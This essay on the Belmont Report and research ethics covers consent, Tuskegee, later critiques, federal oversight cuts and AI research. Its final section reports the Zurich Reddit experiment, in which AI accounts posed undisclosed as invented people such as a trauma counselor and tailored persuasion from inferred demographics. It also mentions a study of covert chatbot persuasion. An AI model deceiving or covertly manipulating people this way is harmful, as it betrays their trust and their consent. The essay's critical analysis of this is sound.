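In practice, respect for persons mainly requires informed consent, which the commissioners divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. They rejected two existing standards for how much information to give. Medical practice relied on what doctors customarily disclose, which the commissioners considered inadequate because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. They also rejected the malpractice-law standard of what a reasonable patient would want to know, since someone volunteering to take on risk may want to know more than a patient who needs treatment. They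 tentatively suggested a standard of "the reasonable volunteer", under which researchers should tell people enough to decide whether to take part, including that the procedure is not necessary for their care and that perhaps nobody fully understands it.

Some studies would fail if the subjects knew everything. A psychologist who wants to measure what people remember without trying cannot warn them about the memory test. The commissioners allowed incomplete disclosure on three conditions:

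- It is truly necessary to accomplish the goals of the research.
- The undisclosed risks are no more than minimal.
- The researchers have an adequate plan to debrief the subjects, when appropriate, and to give them the results.

Researchers may never hide risks to secure cooperation, and they must answer direct questions truthfully.

Under the Belmont Report, researchers are responsible for checking that subjects understand what they are told, and this duty grows with the risk. If a subject cannot fully understand, researchers need permission from someone likely to act in the subject's interest. Researchers should still respect the subject's own objection unless the study offers a therapy that is unavailable elsewhere. Consent must also be voluntary, so researchers may not use coercion (an overt threat of harm) or undue influence (an excessive or improper reward or other overture). An ordinary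 inducement can become undue influence when the subject is especially vulnerable.

### Beneficence and the assessment of risks

The Commission defined beneficence as an obligation, though people often use the word for kindness beyond the call of duty. The obligation has two rules: do not harm, and maximize possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. These rules conflict because doctors cannot learn what is harmful without exposing someone to risk.

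Beneficence therefore requires a systematic assessment of risks and benefits. A committee should first ask whether the assumptions behind the study are valid. It should then separate the probability of each harm from its severity, since "high risk" can refer to either, and compare the investigator's estimates with known facts or other studies. Harm can be psychological, physical, legal, social or economic, and it can fall on families and on society as well as on the subjects. The commissioners expected numbers to be available only rarely. They listed five considerations for deciding whether a study is justified:

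1. Brutal or inhumane treatment of subjects is never justified.
2. Researchers should reduce risks to those necessary for the objective, and should ask whether they need human subjects at all.
3. If a study carries a significant risk of serious impairment, the committee should be extraordinarily insistent on a justification, which will usually be a likely benefit to the subject.
4. Researchers who want to use vulnerable people must show that it is appropriate to involve them.
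5. The consent documents and procedures must set out the relevant risks and benefits thoroughly.

Risks to subjects normally carry special weight, but benefits to other people alone can sometimes justify a study, as long as the researchers protect the subjects' rights.

### Justice and the selection of subjects

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. The Belmont Report lists five accepted formulas for fair distribution: an equal share for each person, or a share according to individual need, effort, societal contribution or merit. It does not choose among them, although they can give different answers. If a promising drug trial has too few places, equal treatment suggests a lottery, while need suggests taking the sickest patients.

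The Belmont Report gives firmer guidance on selecting subjects. Researchers should not reserve promising studies for patients they favor, or choose only "undesirable" people for risky ones. At the level of society, some groups should be chosen before others, such as adults before children. Researchers should not repeatedly select welfare patients, racial minorities or people in institutions merely because they are easy to reach or manipulate. If publicly funded research leads to a treatment, its benefits should not go only to people who can afford it.

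The commissioners saw that a system could be unjust even if every researcher and review board acted fairly. If most research hospitals serve poor neighborhoods, for example, fair selection within each hospital will still put most of the burden of research on the poor. The commissioners asked individual institutions to keep the problem in mind but did not expect them to solve it.

### Questions the report leaves open

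The report does not rank the three principles. Beauchamp says he and the commissioners meant them to start with equal weight in any deliberation, but he thinks that in practice respect for persons came first, beneficence second and justice "a distant third". A study normally cannot begin without valid consent. Jonsen agrees that respect for persons comes first, and attributes this to the commissioners' wish to reject the argument that benefits to society justify overriding a subject's rights.

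In the report's third footnote, the commissioners declined to make policy on "social experimentation" because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research, and they left the subject to a successor body. They did not define the term, which usually means testing a social policy, such as a new welfare rule, on some people.

The Belmont Report also left out conflicts of interest. Jonsen finds this "a little bizarre", because writers in the 1960s had often discussed doctors who experiment on their own patients. Toulmin told HHS that people around the Commission often talked about such conflicts informally, and that he wished the report had mentioned them.

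### The principles applied to the Tuskegee study

Jonsen calls the Tuskegee study "a constant echo" in the commissioners' discussions. Beauchamp remembers it as a warning in the background that they seldom discussed in detail. The Belmont Report mentions the study only under justice, although the study breached requirements under all three of the report's principles. The report also places the study in the 1940s, but it began in 1932.

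| What the PHS did | Requirement it breached | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Told the men it was treating "bad blood" and hid the study's purpose | Adequate information about purpose and risks | Respect for persons |
| Called a diagnostic spinal tap "special free treatment" | Subjects must know when a procedure is not for their care | Respect for persons |
| Offered meals and burial money to very poor men | No undue influence on vulnerable people | Respect for persons |
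| Asked doctors, a clinic and the draft board not to treat the men | No obstruction of people's own choices | Respect for persons |
| Never offered the men penicillin | Do not harm | Beneficence |
| Moved newly infected controls into the other group | A valid study design | Beneficence |
| Made no attempt to protect wives and children | Attention to risks for families | Beneficence |
| Used poor Black men to study a disease found in every population | No selection for easy availability or manipulability | Justice |

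The burial money is the most debatable entry, since $50 was not an excessive sum. The lies are a much clearer breach, although a PHS doctor could have argued that they passed one of the Commission's tests, that deception be "truly necessary", because the men would have left if they had known the truth. Withholding penicillin was likewise necessary to a study of untreated syphilis. A test of what the research needs gives little protection when the aim of the research is itself the problem. The study fails on other grounds, because the undisclosed risks were far more than minimal, nobody planned to debrief the men, and the PHS hid the danger to keep their cooperation.

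### Principles or cases

All three principles condemn the Tuskegee study, so there is no need to weigh them against each other. The commissioners had much more trouble with research that exposes children to more than minimal risk without any prospect of helping them. Some thinkers would forbid it, but a ban could block a study that would end an epidemic. Jonsen says the commissioners nearly deadlocked over this question, with polio research as the model case. They recommended national public review of such studies when a local board could not settle the matter, so that the reviewers would know exactly how urgent the need was and how large the risk was.

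Toulmin wrote that the commissioners agreed about particular cases but "could not agree why they agreed", since Catholics and humanists each gave reasons from their own traditions. He argued that theory could not have been the source of their certainty, because they were surer that a certain consent procedure was right for five-year-olds than they were of any theory behind it. In his view, principles mainly connect a person's moral judgments to wider religious or philosophical beliefs. Jonsen took a milder position in *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, an address to a later national commission. He said the commissioners believed in principles but "worked as casuists", meaning that they reasoned by starting from particular cases and comparing them.

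Beauchamp, by contrast, says the commissioners were in "complete agreement" on the three categories when he arrived and argued only over what the categories meant and how they related to one another. The dates partly support him. The commissioners chose the three principles in February 1976, before they finished their reports on prisoners, children and people in mental institutions, and they used the principles in the children's report. The principles were therefore more than an explanation added at the end. But Beauchamp also checked his drafts against the finished reports to remove inconsistencies, so the cases shaped the principles too.

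The two accounts are compatible if "principle" means different things in them. Two people can share the rule that researchers must respect persons while one bases it on God's law and the other on human reason. Toulmin showed that the commissioners disagreed about the basis for their principles, but not that the three shared headings were useless. In 2004 he said the headings did not need to change, and his complaint by then was that the commissioners had thought too little about how to balance them.

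Reasoning from cases also has weaknesses. A Commonweal review of *The Abuse of Casuistry*, which Jonsen and Toulmin wrote after their work for the Commission, objected that casuists have often been insensitive to "macro-ethical" questions. The objection applies to research, because a board that judges one study at a time may never notice that most subjects come from the same neighborhoods. Jonsen warned that if researchers hear they may balance principles case by case, some will keep finding exceptions that suit them. He wanted to keep the principles firm and have people with a strict sense of what counts as an exception argue the hard cases face to face.

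### Three principles or four

Beauchamp objected that respect for persons was a "mishmash". He argued that protecting a child or an unconscious patient from harm is a form of beneficence and has little to do with respecting a choice. The report therefore treats the same problem sometimes under respect for persons and sometimes under beneficence. Ryan did not want to reopen the question, and Beauchamp lost the argument. One can defend the Commission's version by pointing to people who are only partly able to decide. For them, the report calls for researchers to seek a guardian's permission and also listen to the people themselves, and both can reasonably count as respect.

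Beauchamp had more freedom in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), which he wrote with the ethicist James Childress. They used four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Jonsen describes this as the Belmont framework with beneficence split in two. Beauchamp denies that the book copied the report. He says that he and Childress began the book about a year before he joined the Commission's staff, and that ideas passed in both directions between the two works.

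Separating non-maleficence from beneficence matters most when the person who suffers the harm is not the one who benefits. At Willowbrook, researchers infected children with hepatitis partly to learn how to protect others. A single principle of beneficence makes it easy to weigh the children's illness against the knowledge gained. A separate principle of non-maleficence makes the injury an objection in its own right, though not an absolute one. The Commission would reply that "do not harm" is already the first of its two rules of beneficence, and that a review board has to consider harms and benefits together anyway. A careful board can reach the same decision under either version, but the four principles make the injury harder to overlook.

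### The 2017 critique

Friesen, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Belmont Report?* (2017), argued that research had outgrown the report. BioEdge's *Has the venerable Belmont Report passed its use-by date?* lists the five gaps they identified:

- an inadequate line between research and practice
- no recognition of harms that fall on communities
- too little about transparency
- an emphasis on protection when many people now want to participate
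- problems with how the principles apply

Jonsen had already conceded much of the first point. New diagnostic tests and off-label uses of drugs (uses that regulators have not approved) spread widely without proper study, and he said they "mess up our nice little clean distinction". But a blurred definition does not by itself show what a committee should review, as Emily Caldes and Jennifer McCormick pointed out in a comment on the article. Friesen and colleagues agreed in their response that the definition of research and the scope of oversight "can and perhaps should come apart".

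The gap on communities is the most serious. Even if every donor in a small ethnic group consents to a genetic study, the results could lead insurers or employers to treat the whole group as diseased. This would harm members who never took part, and no individual's consent could have authorized that harm. The commissioners did mention risks to "special groups" in society, but they gave such groups no say in whether a study goes ahead. Jonsen feared that more emphasis on community would revive the old argument that individuals must serve the common good. That is a sound reason not to let a community volunteer its members, but it doesn't justify ignoring harm to the community.

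Beauchamp accepts the criticism about participation. He says the commissioners had a "lopsided" view of research as a burden, which changed when AIDS patients demanded access to experimental drugs. The Belmont Report does begin to address the problem, since it tells researchers not to reserve potentially beneficial studies for patients they favor.

Friesen and colleagues called for "a tune-up, if not a complete overhaul" of the Belmont Report. Beauchamp thought the text was adequate and that the failure was in training researchers and board members to use it. Jonsen wanted to keep the three principles and add a section called "Frontiers" on newer problems. He also wanted a standing national board to interpret the principles, much as the Supreme Court interprets the Constitution. The Commission had recommended such a board for questions that local committees could not resolve, but two decades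 later, Jonsen said, it existed only "in ghostly form" in the federal regulations.

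## The Belmont principles in federal rules and in AI ethics since 1981

The Belmont Report was not legally binding, but in January 1981 HHS, the successor to HEW, issued revised regulations that turned its three principles into conditions for IRB approval of a study. Under these rules, researchers must minimize risks and justify those that remain by the expected benefits, select subjects equitably, and normally obtain informed consent.

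The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, issued similar rules the same month. In 1991 more than a dozen other departments and agencies adopted the core of the HHS regulations, which became the Common Rule. They revised it in 2017, and most of the changes took effect in 2019. Consent forms must now begin with the key information, and a study at several US institutions normally needs approval from one IRB instead of one at each. *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) quotes Molly Klote, a former OHRP director, as saying that nobody has collected data on whether these two changes work.

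### Who must follow the rules

The Common Rule covers research that a participating agency conducts or funds. The FDA's rules cover trials of the products it regulates, even if a private company funds them entirely. NIST, the federal standards institute, has described the rules as applying only to government research, not to industry. That description is roughly right for technology companies but leaves out drug and device trials.

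Most research that companies do on their own users falls under neither set of rules. Federally funded research can also fall outside the Common Rule, depending on the data. Research that uses only existing information about people counts as human-subjects research only if that information is identifiable and private, and posts on an open forum are generally not private. The Common Rule also exempts some studies that reuse existing data, including those that use publicly available identifiable information or record private information so that people can't readily be identified.

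| Activity | Do the federal rules apply? |
|---|---|
| A university uses an NIH grant to test a therapy chatbot on volunteers | Yes, under the Common Rule |
| A company runs a drug trial to win FDA approval | Yes, under the FDA's rules |
| A company tries two versions of a chatbot on its customers | Usually not |
| A university uses federal money to train a model on public forum posts | Usually not, because the posts are not private |
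| A hospital trains a model on patient records without names or other identifiers | Often not, or the study is exempt |

### Federal oversight since 2025

The offices that interpret and enforce these rules have shrunk sharply. HHS ended the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections on March 31, 2025. The committee had advised the department since 2003, and its recent work included guidance on AI in human-subjects research, according to Mondaq's *HHS cuts impacting human subject research*. Klote lost her job as OHRP's director that July, after six months in the post.

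OHRP had 10 employees in June 2026, less than half as many as in February 2025, according to Puresource News. When HHS set up the office in 2000, it was advised to keep at least 42 employees there. OHRP oversees about 2,300 IRBs, according to the Report on Research Compliance, a trade newsletter. An HHS spokesperson said that OHRP "remains fully engaged and capable".

One unfinished case suggests otherwise. In 2021 OHRP learned that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. OHRP found failures in the institute's ethics review and halted all HHS-funded clinical research there. In December 2024 the institute signed an agreement that called for at least one on-site visit within a year, but Puresource News reported in June 2026 that the visit had not happened. Puresource News also reported that OHRP had stopped its free educational activities.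 That seems overstated, since HHS added three of the office's existing courses to a public health training network in spring 2026.

The office was weak before the cuts. *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2025), an article for the advocacy group Public Citizen, notes that the office could only ever inspect a few IRBs. Klote wanted to deregulate and streamline, and told Defino that the layoffs had stopped that work too. HHS has since listed a forthcoming change to the Common Rule as part of the administration's deregulation program. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a critical newsletter article, reports that the change would redefine undue influence on vulnerable subjects.

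### The principles as a model for AI

Writers on AI have used this history in three ways. Some borrow the Belmont principles, some want an institution with an IRB's powers, and some ask how existing IRBs should review AI research.

Computer security researchers borrowed the principles before the current AI boom. People who studied networks of hijacked computers could read the owners' data or disable their machines without meeting them. The Menlo Report (2012), sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, adapted the three principles to such work and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It also recommended that researchers consider everyone a study might affect, not only its subjects.

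*Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) proposed a different fourth principle. McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found that about 9 percent of papers from 2021 to 2023 at two major AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, involved collecting new data from people. Of those papers, only 25.8 percent reported independent ethical review and 17.5 percent reported informed consent. The share of such papers reporting a review was 53.6 percent at NeurIPS and 9.9 percent at AAAI. McKee used a language model to classify the papers. Some researchers may have obtained a review without mentioning it, so the true rates are probably higher.

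McKee adds a principle of accountability, the duty of researchers to explain their work and answer for its consequences. The main reason is the power of companies, which may want results that do not serve participants and have far more money and legal expertise than participants do. Companies may also ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Even if an agreement lets participants report harm, its legal language may scare them out of doing so. Accountability therefore addresses the conflicts of interest that Jonsen and Toulmin thought the Belmont Report should have discussed. But McKee's definition does not specify who could punish a company that refuses to explain itself.

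A more basic problem is deciding who counts as a participant. AI developers pay many people online to label images or rate a model's answers. The Association for Computational Linguistics distinguishes these workers from human subjects in its checklist for authors. McKee favors counting them as participants, partly because some have to read disturbing material. The argument is strong, because the material is just as harmful to people classed as workers.

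The Belmont principles are harder to apply outside research. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI models of how a particular person thinks. In one hypothetical case, a clinic builds a model of a patient, Diego, from his therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use, and his therapist tests possible treatments on the model first. If Diego says that involving his family would hurt him but the model predicts that it would help, the therapist has to decide which to believe.

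The clinic is planning treatment, so its work would probably count as practice under the Belmont Report, and no IRB would review it. The same is true of an employer who simulates which workers might resign. Bonagiri and colleagues want independent review in proportion to the risk, with separate permission for collecting data, modeling the person and acting on the results. Their case supports Friesen and colleagues' view that the definition of research should not determine what needs oversight.

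Some hospitals already review algorithms outside research. At a 2024 OHRP workshop, Michael Pencina of Duke University described a Duke committee that reviews every algorithm that could affect patient care. It gives the least attention to algorithms that follow standard care and the most to those derived from data. Diego's model would get the closest review.

### Consent for training data

Kristen Greene and colleagues at NIST applied all three principles to AI in *Avoiding Past Mistakes in Unethical Human Subjects Research* (2024). They argued that collecting people's data from the web without their consent violates respect for persons. On justice, they worried more about wrongly excluding groups than about exploiting convenient ones. A face recognition system trained mostly on one group's faces will be worse at telling people from other groups apart.

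One obvious objection to requiring consent is that nobody can ask millions of people for permission. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), a summary of the workshop, reports a second objection from Benjamin Silverman, who chairs an IRB at the hospital group Mass General Brigham. He said that people who agree to join studies are not typical of the population. If developers use only their data, the resulting models may work badly for everyone else, in which case requiring consent would serve respect for persons at the expense of justice.

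AI can identify the people in supposedly anonymous records by matching the records against other datasets, so Silverman warned that anonymization may give "a false sense of security". The revised Common Rule requires agencies to reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, but datasets that developers have already copied will stay in circulation even if the agencies change their definition.

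The Belmont system never required individual consent in every case. The Common Rule lets an IRB waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would not be practicable otherwise. Researchers already use large sets of medical records this way. Silverman suggested combining such waivers with public notice, and raised the possibility of building large datasets from people who have consented. A company that scrapes the web gets neither individual consent nor IRB approval. The lack of IRB approval is harder to excuse, since a company could practicably ask one committee even if it couldn't ask millions of people.

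A system whose data represent people fairly can still be used unfairly. McKee points out that developers may collect more images of racial minorities to reduce errors, and police may then use the improved system against those same communities. Greene and colleagues' remedy for exclusion is therefore incomplete unless someone considers the system's purpose.

### Legal force and the power to stop work

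Greene said that her team was "not advocating more government regulation" and that companies could choose whether to adopt ethical review. The objection is that a company with the most to gain from skipping review can skip it. Patton (2025), in *We need a Belmont report for AI*, wants a similar report backed by law, and argues that the original mattered because it changed medicine "with the force of law".

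The Belmont Report was not legally binding, and HEW's first binding rules on IRBs came five years before HEW published it. HHS traces OHRP's enforcement powers to the department's regulations, which require institutions that do HHS-supported research to promise in writing to comply. The report has since gained a small legal role under the revised Common Rule, which requires agency heads to follow its principles when they decide whether the rule covers a particular activity. The commissioners left ordinary treatment out of their proposals, though Patton describes the report as a new basis for how doctors treat patients.

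Patton's proposal still holds after these corrections because it includes the legal infrastructure as well as the report. The history offers less support for his hope of acting before harm occurs, since Congress passed the 1974 law only after Tuskegee and other scandals.

Universities accepted IRBs because they wanted federal grants, which a large AI company can do without. The FDA is a better precedent for companies, because a drug maker that skips ethical review risks losing the right to sell its product. But the pressure the FDA applies also varies. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the OHRP workshop, noted that the FDA had authorized 950 AI-based medical devices and that their makers typically do not need to show clinical evidence.

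In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose committees with a veto modeled on the IRB's. The committees could block the transfer or use of AI research when there is a credible risk that someone will turn it into a weapon. Universities could write this power into licenses, and funders could make it a condition of grants. They argue that without this power, ethics statements become a substitute for changing decisions.

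They support the proposal with a simple model. If n people or offices share responsibility equally, each holds 1/n of it. Each additional link in the chain cooperates with probability α, so the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(n−1)/n. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this is about 13 percent. They set the share at 100 percent for a system with a veto, so the veto's advantage is an assumption of the model, not a result. A real committee may be understaffed, badly informed or afraid to use its power.

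The IRB precedent is also less complete than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. The Common Rule does bar an institution's officials from approving a study that its IRB has rejected, but it does not contain the protection against retaliation that they attribute to it. They also say that IRBs "demonstrably" reduced research harms, but offer no comparison that would separate the effect of IRBs from that of stricter journals, lawsuits or changing professional attitudes.

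IRBs would also be the wrong bodies to judge weapons risks. Under the Common Rule, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, as risks of the research. A board could approve a surveillance study because it treats the volunteers well, even if the finished system will harm thousands of other people. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose a separate committee with its own triggers for review.

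Stanford University, for example, set up an Ethics and Society Review board in 2020. It asks applicants for certain grants to identify harms to society and plan how to reduce them before they receive the money. This answers the objection about people who are not subjects, but only for researchers who need the grant. Critics of broader review could still say that nobody can predict how others will use a discovery. That is a good reason to limit a veto to specific, credible dangers, as Sahoo and colleagues propose.

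### Existing review boards and AI research

Speakers at the OHRP workshop concentrated on whether ordinary IRBs should review AI research at all. Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech compared several versions of a study on eating in front of the television. If researchers feed volunteers and watch how much they eat, the volunteers are human subjects, even if a robot first teaches them about food. If the researchers instead train an algorithm on old, anonymous data to predict how much people will eat, they may say that they are only building a tool and that no human subjects are involved. If they start with identifiable data and remove the names themselves, the study may be exempt. Jenkins suspected that different IRBs would decide such cases differently.

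Speakers disagreed about how much more IRBs should do. Pencina wanted them to go beyond their normal role and work with developers. Eric Mah of the University of California, San Diego, feared "mission creep" at boards that already had too much work and might not understand the technology. Silverman thought IRBs clearly had a role but could not do the job alone.

The World Health Organization reached a similar conclusion two years later in *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026). It warned that studies of anonymous or public data can raise ethical problems even when they are exempt from review. Committees may examine a project before its risks are apparent, and private companies might not submit their work at all. A product can go on sale as little as 12 months after the AI research behind it is published, which leaves little time to correct mistakes.

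AI lets researchers produce studies so quickly that sending every exempt study to a committee could overwhelm the system. WHO therefore suggests that funders, journals, regulators and the committees that control access to health data share the work. This is sensible for research that needs their money, data or approval, but it would do little about a company that uses its own data and publishes nothing.

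### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An experiment on Reddit shows how these problems can combine. Over about four months, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. The accounts broke the forum's rules by not disclosing that a language model had written the comments. Some posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some replies, a model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

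The Common Rule did not bind the Swiss team, but the Belmont Report's three conditions for incomplete disclosure are still a useful test.

1. **Necessity.** The researchers argued that people would have reacted differently if they had known. That is true, but they could have recruited volunteers for online debates and told them that some opponents might be AI. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with posts from the forum without experimenting on its members. Complete secrecy was necessary only for measuring the effect on people who did not know they were in a study.
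2. **Minimal risk.** The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal, and the researchers read each comment before posting it. Most users probably lost nothing more than some time. But a survivor of abuse might have confided in the false trauma counselor, and the researchers had no reliable way to know who was vulnerable.
3. **Debriefing.** The researchers informed the moderators when the experiment was over, and many users learned of it from the moderators' announcement. That is a poor substitute for a plan to contact the people who had argued with the accounts. After the outcry the researchers decided not to publish, which the moderators had wanted, but this also made it harder to give the users the results.

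The experiment clearly fails the debriefing condition and probably the other two. It also would not have qualified for the Common Rule's exemption for harmless behavioral experiments, which allows deception only if people agree in advance that researchers may mislead them. An American IRB could still have waived consent if it had accepted that the risk was minimal.

Prior agreement also matters in newer studies of covert persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy. Such a design can meet the Belmont conditions if people, unlike the Reddit users, knowingly join a study and agree that researchers will withhold some details, and if they learn the truth afterwards.

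A university ethics committee had reviewed the Zurich project beforehand. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again. Under the Common Rule, they would have needed IRB approval before making that change.
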